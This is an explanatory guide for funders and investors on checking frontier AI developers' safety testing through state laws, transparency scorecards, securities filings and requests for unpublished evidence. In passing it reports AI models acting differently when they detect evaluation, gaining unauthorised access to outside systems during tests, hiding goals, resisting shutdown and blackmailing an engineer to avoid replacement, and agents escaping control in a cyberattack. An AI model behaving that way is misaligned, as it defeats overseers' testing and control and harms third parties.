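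The law does not set a standard for the testing itself. According to an analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly (2025), developers only have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The analysis also lists an exemption for risks that would result in a loss of equity value, so an incident that wiped out the value of a developer's shares but did little other damage could fall outside the law.

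California's SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage them or whether they follow their framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of one per cent of what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, so a funder that relied on a false statement would need another basis for a claim, such as a contract or securities law. Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies instead on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

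California has since sued a developer over its safety assurances, but under older laws. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

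No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. According to the state's complaint, its subpoenas had produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, even a government that can legally demand evidence can struggle to obtain much beyond what a company has published.

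New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws, all three of which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

The European Union's AI Act gives some funders a more direct way to get documents, because it requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. A cloud partner that builds AI products on a developer's model can therefore ask for this documentation, but a pension fund that only owns shares cannot. The Act also imposes documentation and monitoring duties on the developer, but Abraham and Bucknall criticise such rules for relying on terms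 like "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining them. California's requirement for a new report on a "substantially modified" model has the same problem.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. The report's stated aim is to guide governments in carrying out such laws, so a funder should not treat it as evidence that any particular developer complies. Its list of contributors also shows how small this field is. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

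The rules may soon change, though neither of the two current sets of proposals is law. On 18 November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, describes a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would require public reports on new models but override some state laws on risk disclosure.

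### Whether the card describes the model on sale

Developers keep adjusting models after release, along with the hidden instructions, safety filters and other software around them, so an accurate system card may describe a different version from the one customers use. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects what users experience and the developer does not publicly disclose it.

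They scored nine companies that sell direct access to their own models, and seven hosts, which run other companies' models for customers. The hosts included the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scorecard for developers has 29 questions in seven groups, worth up to 37 points in total. The questions cover topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and whether an outsider can link a safety evaluation to a particular version. They scored the hosts on four separate questions.

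Abraham and Bucknall finalized the questions before scoring began. One scored the companies using public documents and the ordinary access available to software developers, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Where every company scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples.

The developers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4 per cent of the maximum. The table shows their total scores and two of the more detailed results. The percentages account for questions that did not apply to a company.

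| Developer | Points | Per cent | Safety-evaluation questions met, out of 7 | Terms restrict benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2 | 4 | Yes |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9 | 3 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1 | 5 | Yes |
| Google | 18 | 48.6 | 4 | Yes |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5 | 0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5 | 0 | No |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3 | 2 | No |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6 | 4 | No |

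Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, and six compared the safety of successive versions. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model that was evaluated. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can select a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced the results.

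Anthropic came closest. It stated in the Opus 4.7 card that it had run evaluations on the final released version, which customers can select by name. But some of the card's scores for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to measure danger, though it means that not every figure describes the released version.

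Developers announced new models more reliably than changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine kept a public change log, but only two used it to flag changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

Cloud partners should check their own services for similar differences. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria for hosts, but only one disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model, which can affect the model's behaviour. Another host, Replicate,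 labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later confirm that nothing has changed. Replicate's practice shows that developers could link evaluations to deployed models.

A developer's terms of service may also restrict a funder that wants to test a model for itself. Six of the nine developers, including the four with the highest scores, have terms that ban benchmarking or could be applied to it. Cohere bans it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build or assist competing products, which they could apply to benchmarking. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and benchmarking was one of its concerns, according to news reports at the time. Cloud partners that make their own models are at greater risk of being restricted, because the developer can treat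 them as competitors.

The study measures only what outsiders can see, and a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Restricted access to Meta's service during part of the study made several criteria harder to check. Abraham and Bucknall consulted many of the documents in May 2026, before OpenAI released Astra, so individual scores may already be out of date.

### What a disclosure score measures

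The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Bommasani and colleagues, is broader than the Silent Updates scorecard and rates major developers on a wide range of transparency indicators. Its 2025 edition identified disclosure after release as one of the weakest areas. Funders can use such indices to find gaps to ask about, but they can learn little about safety testing from a total score alone.

A funder comparing developers should use the answers to individual questions in Silent Updates and ignore the overall ranking, because only seven of the 37 points concern safety evaluations. Meta came last overall but earned four of those seven points, while Cohere had the highest percentage overall and earned three. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI tied on 15 points, although xAI earned four of the safety-evaluation points and the other two earned none. Developers can also earn points for giving customers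 longer notice before they retire a model, which is useful to those customers but doesn't show how the developer tests for dangerous abilities.

### Whether disclosure rewards good writing

The more weight funders give to published reports, the more developers may spend on writing them instead of on testing. A developer with a large communications team can produce a long, candid-sounding report about mediocre tests.

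A funder can limit the problem by giving credit only for details that a careless developer would struggle to supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers test soundly. If 90 per cent of the sound developers and 80 per cent of the others publish a polished card, seeing one raises the probability that its publisher tests soundly from 50 to only 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Suppose also that 60 per cent of the sound developers state the exact version tested, the number of runs and why any were discarded, but only 10 per cent of the others can do so without lying. Seeing those details raises the probability from 50 to 86 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.7), and their absence lowers it to 31 per cent (0.4 ÷ 1.3).

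A specific false statement is easier for a whistleblower to expose, or for an attorney general to disprove, than a vague assurance that testing was "rigorous". Specific wording also lets outsiders find problems that the developer did not mention. Because Anthropic had published both versions of its weapons threshold, Mowshowitz could show that the company had made it harder to reach. Some developers would still invent the details, and a fine of $1 million would not deter all of them.

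## Reading the prospectus and other securities filings

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe itself in a registration statement, and investors can sue if the description is false. For a first offering, this is usually a Form S-1, which the company files with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and which consists mainly of the prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the SEC declared it effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). A false statement in a system card exposes a developer to a fine of up to $1 million under California's SB 53, while the same statement in a prospectus could expose it to claims for a large part of the money it raised.

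### Why a prospectus carries more weight than a blog post

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company that issues shares liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact when the registration takes effect. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company is also liable for omitting a material fact that the rules require it to state, or that readers need to avoid being misled. Investors do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless, and they usually need not have read the prospectus. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described this liability as virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements.

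Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are liable too, but they have a due-diligence defence if they can prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing the prospectus. A federal court in New York held in *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968) that underwriters must try to verify management's answers. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's offering alongside 20 other underwriters, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. All 22 therefore had a legal reason to ask how Anthropic tests its models. The public will probably never see their questions or Anthropic's answers unless a lawsuit reveals them.

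Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, covers statements made anywhere, including in a system card or an interview, if they are connected with the purchase or sale of securities. But an investor who sues under it must prove much more.

| Where the statement appears | Main legal basis | What an investor must prove about fault |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement, when it takes effect | Section 11 | Nothing against the issuer; directors and underwriters must prove their own diligence |
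| Annual and quarterly reports after listing | Rule 10b-5 | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| System card, blog post or interview | Rule 10b-5, if connected with a purchase or sale of securities | The same |

Under Rule 10b-5, the investor must also show that they relied on the statement and that the deception caused their loss. Courts often presume reliance for widely traded shares. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the part of the rule on misleading statements only if it makes another of the company's statements misleading. A developer that publishes nothing about a failed test may therefore run less legal risk than one that publishes only part of the result.

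Section 11 limits how much investors can recover, because it measures damages from the price they paid or the offer price, whichever is lower. If an investor bought Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83, and the price fell to $60 because a statement about testing turned out to be false, the investor could recover up to $23 a share. An investor who paid $111.50, the price at which trading opened, would lose $51.50 a share but could also recover no more than $23. The issuer can reduce damages further by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

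Some shareholders cannot use Section 11. The technology companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately must rely on their contracts and on Rule 10b-5, because the public registration did not cover those shares. People who buy later on the stock exchange can use Section 11 only if they show that their particular shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). That becomes difficult once employees and early investors sell unregistered shares into the same market.

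None of these rules obliges a developer to test well. A company that tests poorly and describes its testing accurately has complied with them.

### The missing safety auditor

An independent accounting firm audits an issuer's financial statements and signs an opinion on them. The firm consents in writing to the use of its opinion in the registration statement, which makes it liable as an expert for that part under Section 11. US securities law requires no such opinion on safety testing, and the SEC does not provide one. Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that telling investors otherwise is a criminal offence.

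A funder can check whether a company has volunteered an outside opinion on its safety testing by reading the "Experts" section, which prospectuses normally have near the end, and the experts' written consents, which the company files as Exhibit 23. If these name only accountants and lawyers, the prospectus's account of safety testing is the company's own.

Underwriters can generally rely on the accounting firm for the audited figures, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. They must make their own reasonable investigation of everything else, including safety testing, on which no expert has signed an opinion. The law therefore requires more investigation of safety testing than of the audited figures, although underwriters know how to question a revenue figure and may not know what to ask about a hacking test. They could hire a technical adviser, but the law does not specifically require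 it.

Accountants also have two things that a safety auditor would lack: common accounting rules, and a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that inspects the firms auditing listed companies. Two firms working from the same ledgers should arrive at similar revenue. By contrast, METR's estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and no official rule determines which figure a company should give its investors.

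An outside evaluator could take on part of the auditor's role, but it would have good reason to refuse. If an issuer quotes or summarises an expert's report as such in a registration statement, SEC rules require the expert's consent, which opens the expert to liability. Section 11 covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and others whose profession gives authority to their statements, but it is unclear whether a court would include AI evaluators. A small non-profit that signed such a consent for an $81 billion offering would risk bankruptcy over one test report.

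### What Anthropic disclosed about its testing

Anthropic's S-1 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, excluding the financial statements, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The passages about safety testing are scattered, so searching for words such as "evaluation", "safeguard", "third party", "unauthorized" and "insurance" is quicker than reading straight through. The table uses the page numbers in Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026).

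| Page | What Anthropic disclosed | Happened or possible |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | It tracks its own pace of development with lagging indicators, so it may notice an acceleration only afterwards | Possible |
| 46 | Its models behave differently when they detect an evaluation | Happened |
| 48 | Four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests | Happened |
| 48 | Models have become better at hiding goals, so its ability to measure whether they follow instructions may decline | Trend observed; consequence possible |
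| 50 | No single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident | Present condition |
| 52 | It delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month | Happened |
| 145 | Customers it later caught breaking its usage policies supplied 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | Happened |

Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Some abilities might become apparent only after release and force it to withdraw or retrain a model, according to a passage of the filing quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Infobae adds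 that Claude helps audit the safety of the next Claude model. A funder should ask how much of that work people repeat, since a weakness in the older model could affect its judgement of the new one.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote a September draft in which Anthropic wrote that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Two months earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the company had relied on a comparison with a model whose alignment risk it judged very low. The two positions are compatible, but Anthropic had different reasons for writing each document. A system card has to justify a release, while the list of risks in a prospectus protects the company from lawsuits, so its lawyers gain by including every weakness they know of. For each reassuring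 conclusion in a card, it is worth checking the prospectus for a matching warning and judging how much it weakens the conclusion.

The unauthorised access described on page 48 was a failure of the testing itself. A configuration error left models connected to the internet during hacking tests that an outside partner had designed, and the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic later suspended some pre-release hacking tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters report. Anthropic had announced breaches of three organisations in July, so NDTV overstates when it describes the failures as previously undisclosed. Funders would still want to know which tests the company ran in place of the suspended ones, and whether it released any model in the meantime.

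Anthropic said it delayed the training described on page 52 to better protect the model and its intellectual property from theft, so the delay is not an example of a safety test stopping a model. It shows some willingness to accept a costly delay for security, but it is little evidence of what the company would do after a bad test result.

The revenue figure on page 145, well outside the risk section, is one of the most useful in the filing. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It had another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, who reviewed the S-1 in his newsletter, thezvi. On those figures, customers who broke the rules paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion before Anthropic caught them. Many of the violations may not have involved dangerous uses, and the figure excludes anyone Anthropic never caught. Still, a funder can ask about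 the figure again next year, which makes it more useful than a warning that safeguards "may be circumvented."

Insurers might have provided another outside check, since a company would want to inspect a developer's safety tests before covering a catastrophe, but that inspection won't happen if no insurer can write such a policy. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as accepting embedded evaluators, who get access close to an employee's, while making other steps to slow development depend on the whole industry. Investors can't yet tell from a promise to admit evaluators what those evaluators will find.

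Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Infobae treats it as a record of the year's accidents and counts at least four risks that had already happened. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and notes that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the company gave details of particular accidents, whose omission a court could hold against it, but stayed general about the largest dangers, where nobody can easily prove it wrong.

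### The amount spent on safety

Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic described its safety work as resource-intensive in the September draft but did not disclose what it spent on safety research. Accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. Earlier that month, Anthropic had reported outside the filing that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

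The 6 per cent figure covers one week and only research computing. If research used 40 per cent of all Anthropic's computing, a share invented for illustration, safety research would account for 2.4 per cent of the total. The figure also excludes salaries and outside evaluators' fees, and it depends on what the company counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as safety research or as ordinary product development, and the choice might change the 6 per cent considerably.

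A funder could ask for the same measure every quarter, with a written definition and the figure for the busiest weeks before a launch. It would still measure only effort, since a developer could double the computing it uses for safety and still run the wrong tests.

### Reading a risk factor

SEC rules require companies to explain how each risk affects them specifically. Risks that could apply to any company go at the end of the risk section, under the heading "General Risk Factors", and a risk section longer than 15 pages needs a short summary. Even so, companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News.

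A reader can quickly spot a generic risk by swapping in a competitor's name and seeing whether the sentence still holds. A warning that safeguards may be circumvented, outdated or accidentally disabled would fit any developer. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's filing also says that in September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets. Outsiders can check a claim this specific, and an error would embarrass the company.

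It matters just as much whether a company writes that something happened or that it could happen. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A reader who stopped there might think that nothing like this had happened on any scale, because the account of the four models is elsewhere in the document. A funder should list the incidents already on public record, search the filing for each one, and note whether the company describes it as an event or only as a possibility.

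In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reasoned that a warning about what might happen can mislead investors when the company knows it has already happened. The case began with a software flaw, discovered by Google in 2018, that had exposed private data of users of its Google+ social network. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court let the shareholders' case proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

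The same court went further in a case against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The court found that shareholders could sue even though the harm to Facebook's business had not yet appeared when the company gave the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it. The SEC had already obtained $100 million from Facebook in 2019 over similar statements.

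Other courts are more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, rejected a claim that a restaurant company should have written that a risk "is" affecting its results, rather than that it "may" affect them. The court reasoned that risk factors warn about the future and that investors would not draw conclusions about the present from them. Anthropic is headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, which takes the stricter approach, but shareholders might be able to sue elsewhere.

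The S-1 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a filing describes something that has happened or something that might. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, models including its own have tried to resist shutdown and behaved in ways resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company confined this concern to future systems and did not allege that Claude behaves this way now. The two reports may refer to different passages. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a staged scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. A passage about future models alone would therefore have been incomplete, but investors would struggle to argue that Anthropic had concealed something it published more than a year earlier.

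Under a test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether a company must disclose a possible future event depends on how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. For a company worth $2 trillion, a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident that halved its value is an expected loss of $5 billion, which most investors would want to know about.

### When a safety claim can support a lawsuit

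Courts distinguish statements of fact from opinions and from sales talk, which lawyers call puffery. Anthropic's founders described the company to prospective shareholders as "deeply values-driven", according to Boston 25 News. A court would very likely treat that as puffery, because nobody could prove it false. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York dismissed a claim over an insurer's general statements about its commitment to integrity and legal compliance for much the same reason. A developer's claim that it tested the released version of a model in 300 runs is a statement of fact, and it is false if those runs used an earlier version.

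In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An issuer can still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if omitting something about the basis for the opinion makes it misleading. The Court's example of a misleading omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

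The same reasoning should apply to the statement "we believe our safeguards are adequate". An investor would normally assume that somebody had tested the safeguards and that the results broadly supported the belief. If the only test had failed, or the company's own testers had advised against release, the statement could be misleading even if the chief executive sincerely believed it. One employee's dissent would probably not make it misleading, since the Court accepted that reasonable investors expect some facts to weigh against a stated opinion.

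Specific reassurances about safety can be costly, as an SEC case against Boeing shows. After the first crash of a 737 MAX, in 2018, Boeing said the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC found that an internal review had already identified a safety issue with the plane's flight-control software. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

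The SEC's best-known cases on AI concern what a product could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, had claimed that its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders still needed human help. That April it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were making them by hand. In each case, outsiders could eventually compare the claim with the product. A false account of a developer's hacking tests would be harder to expose because the evidence is in internal logs.

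Shareholders have also begun to sue over the safety of AI systems. In August 2025, a Tesla investor filed a proposed class action alleging that the company hid the risk that its self-driving vehicles, including its new robotaxis, were dangerous. California's suit against OpenAI includes allegations about monitoring and secure testing, though it is not based on securities law. OpenAI's investors could make similar allegations under Rule 10b-5 if they had relied on the company's assurances about monitoring and testing when they bought shares and could prove intent or recklessness.

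Federal law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they include meaningful warnings, but this protection excludes forecasts made in an initial public offering. Stating a plan to expand safety testing therefore carries somewhat more legal risk for a developer in its prospectus than in the next year's annual report.

### SpaceX and other companies' filings

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also issued a prospectus in 2026. Risk factors took up around 38 of the 277 pages in its main body, or 14 per cent, according to Wang and Soni. They took up about 31 per cent of Anthropic's September draft and about 28 per cent of the public version. SpaceX's risk factors also cover rockets and satellites, so fewer than 38 pages deal with xAI's models.

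Page counts are a poor measure of candour. A long section may reflect cautious lawyers, real danger or repetition, and Mowshowitz found plenty of repetition in Anthropic's. The structure of the two companies matters more, because materiality depends on the company as a whole. A testing failure that would be important to investors in Anthropic might be minor for SpaceX, which earns much of its money from launches and satellite internet. SpaceX can therefore lawfully disclose less about the same kind of model, as can other diversified companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. A funder comparing SpaceX with Anthropic should search both prospectuses for the same few subjects, such as models that recognise tests, unauthorised actions and failed safeguards, and note which company gives dates and details.

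Other companies' filings can supply facts that a developer leaves out. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, when Anthropic itself had made no public filings. Anyone can find these filings for free with the full-text search in EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Most of them probably concern contracts, customers and investments, so they are more useful for checking a developer's commitments to its partners than for learning about its tests.

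A listed developer must publish annual and quarterly reports and announce certain events between them. It must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. This rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so a developer whose model broke into someone else's system during a test might not have to report it. A funder that wants such notices should ask for them in its contract.

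### What the share sale showed

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range. Buyers paid $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company before costs and the rest to existing holders. The shares opened 34 per cent higher the next day. By then, investors had had more than three weeks to read about the four models and the limits of Anthropic's tests.

The strong demand is equally consistent with investors having checked the testing and found it sound, having decided that testing would not affect their returns, or never having looked at it. Anthropic's growth gave them other reasons to buy. Outlook India reported that the company's second-quarter revenue was 1,368 per cent higher than a year earlier.

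Few buyers would have gained much by investigating on their own. If a fund planned to buy $100 million of shares, about 0.12 per cent of the offering, a technical review might show that they were worth 1 per cent less than the price. Not buying would then save the fund at most $1 million, and the review could easily cost more. Each fund could reasonably hope that the underwriters or a larger investor had done the work.

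A price movement on news about testing would be better evidence that investors were paying attention to testing. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by about 4 per cent on news of its third-quarter revenue. A similar fall after the company disclosed a weakness in its tests would suggest that investors valued sound testing, but it would not show that they had verified any of it.

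## Requesting unpublished evidence and running one's own tests

A private investor negotiating a large stake is better placed than a fund buying a small part of a public offering to ask a developer for unpublished evidence and pay specialists to interpret it. The private investor has more to lose and can still refuse to sign, while the fund gains little from investigating the developer's tests on its own.

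### What a check is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor is considering a stake of $500 million. It sees a 20 per cent chance that the developer's safety testing is seriously defective, in which case the stake would lose 30 per cent of its value. A technical review would find 60 per cent of such defects. The expected loss that the review could prevent is:

$500 million × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = $18 million

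The investor can justify spending up to $18 million on the review if it can still withdraw or lower its price when the findings arrive. If it has already signed without that right, the review saves it nothing. For a $20 million stake, the same calculation gives a limit of $720,000, so smaller investors have good reason to share a reviewer.

False alarms reduce the review's value. Suppose the review also wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound developers, and each time the investor walks away from a deal that would have earned it $50 million. These false alarms would occur in 8 per cent of reviews (0.8 × 0.1) and cost an average of $4 million per review, leaving the review worth $14 million. Only 60 per cent of bad findings would be correct (0.12 ÷ 0.20), so the investor should ask further questions before withdrawing. After a clean review, the chance of defective testing would fall from 20 to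 10 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.80).

The likely cost is far below either figure. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give a sample work plan for a developer's own auditors, which allots 100 days to examining how the company tests for hacking ability. At a hypothetical rate of $5,000 a day, that comes to $500,000. Time is probably the tighter limit, since even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, and a popular developer may close a funding round sooner.

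### Seven things to request

The table lists the requests in rough order of value to a private investor.

| Request | What it would reveal | Why the developer may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted risk reports | The full argument that a model is safe enough, including the evidence left out of the public version | Hazardous details about weapons or hacking; security; trade secrets |
| Full test logs for a sample of tests | Discarded runs, scoring choices, the effort spent drawing out abilities | Attack methods that others could copy; test questions that lose their value if they leak |
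| List of tests planned but not run | Gaps that no published result can show | Clues to unreleased products; embarrassment |
| Internal audit reports | Whether staff follow the written procedures, and which faults remain open | A ready-made list of weaknesses for an attacker |
| Incident records | How safeguards fail in practice and how quickly anyone notices | Flaws not yet repaired; customers' data; pending lawsuits |
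| Minutes of release decisions | Who objected, and what evidence the decision-makers saw | Business strategy; material for future lawsuits |
| Interviews with test staff | Shortcuts, doubts and disagreements that nobody wrote down | Loss of control over the answers; fear that rivals will recruit the staff |

The risk report comes first because the developer's staff have already gathered the evidence and explained their reasoning. A reviewer can read it in a few days and see which tests its conclusion depends on. The reviewer can then check the logs to see whether those tests support the conclusion.

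The investor should choose which logs to review itself, either at random or with extra weight on the tests that matter most. If a developer ran 50 tests and five have a serious flaw, a random sample of ten has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the five, and a random sample of 20 has a 93 per cent chance. A sample the developer picked could easily include none. The chances of finding a flaw are lower if the reviewer might not recognise it, so the reviewer needs to be someone who has run such tests.

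Listing the tests that were not run takes a developer little effort and reveals little dangerous information. An investor should ask for the test plan as it stood before testing began, because the developer could later write one that leaves out the tests it skipped. The investor can then ask who cancelled each missing test and why.

A company can have excellent written procedures and still follow them poorly. Gomez and colleagues recount that before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Internal audits are meant to find such gaps between policy and practice. In an example Gomez and colleagues invented, an audit finds that a company's routine deletion of old data destroyed the records needed to investigate an incident. A developer asked for its audit reports may reply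 that it has none on safety testing, which is also useful to know. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that checks on developers covered company-wide risk management as well as particular technical claims.

They suggest checking the minutes for any release that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, and the governance records for at least one occasion when the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If the framework has never changed a decision, the developer may have been cautious all along or may never have taken the framework seriously, and the test staff can often say which.

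Interviews work best at the end of a review, when the reviewer knows what to ask about. The investor should choose some of the interviewees itself and speak to them without their managers present. Even so, employees who own shares in the company have a financial reason to be reassuring.

### Judging a refusal and finding another route

Knowing how sensitive a document is helps an investor judge whether a refusal to share it is reasonable. Gomez and colleagues rate governance records, including board minutes, as a low security risk because disclosing them would mainly risk the company's reputation. They rate written procedures as moderately sensitive, and incident records and interviews as medium to high. Technical material such as logs and model weights is the most sensitive. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold transcripts of successful attacks, but a weak reason to withhold minutes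 of a meeting about a launch date.

Redaction is the simplest compromise. The investor should ask the developer to mark each removed passage with its approximate length and the reason for removing it. A developer that removes the steps of a biological experiment but leaves in the score and the number of runs protects the public without hiding the result. If it also removes the number of runs, it must have a reason other than public safety.

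A reviewer can instead read everything under a promise of secrecy and report only conclusions. The two parties should first agree on the exact questions, such as whether the tested version matches the released one and whether any undisclosed test contradicts the risk report. They should also agree that the reviewer may answer "I did not see enough to tell". Otherwise, a reviewer who has seen very little may feel pressure to approve. Auditors make a similar distinction between reasonable assurance, which requires sufficient evidence, and limited assurance, which they can give with less.

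When the evaluator METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist, and METR judged where the evidence was strong or limited. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect much of the underlying sensitive evidence. An investor commissioning similar work should ask which conclusions depend on the developer's unverified statements.

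A supervised reading room lets the investor's reviewer read the material directly. In the version Gomez and colleagues describe, the reviewer works on a remote desktop cut off from outside networks, with copying, external drives and screenshots disabled. The reviewer goes to the developer's headquarters to see the most sensitive items. The system logs everything the reviewer does, which protects against theft but also lets the developer work out what the investor suspects. The investor can reduce that problem by having the reviewer open a broad range of files.

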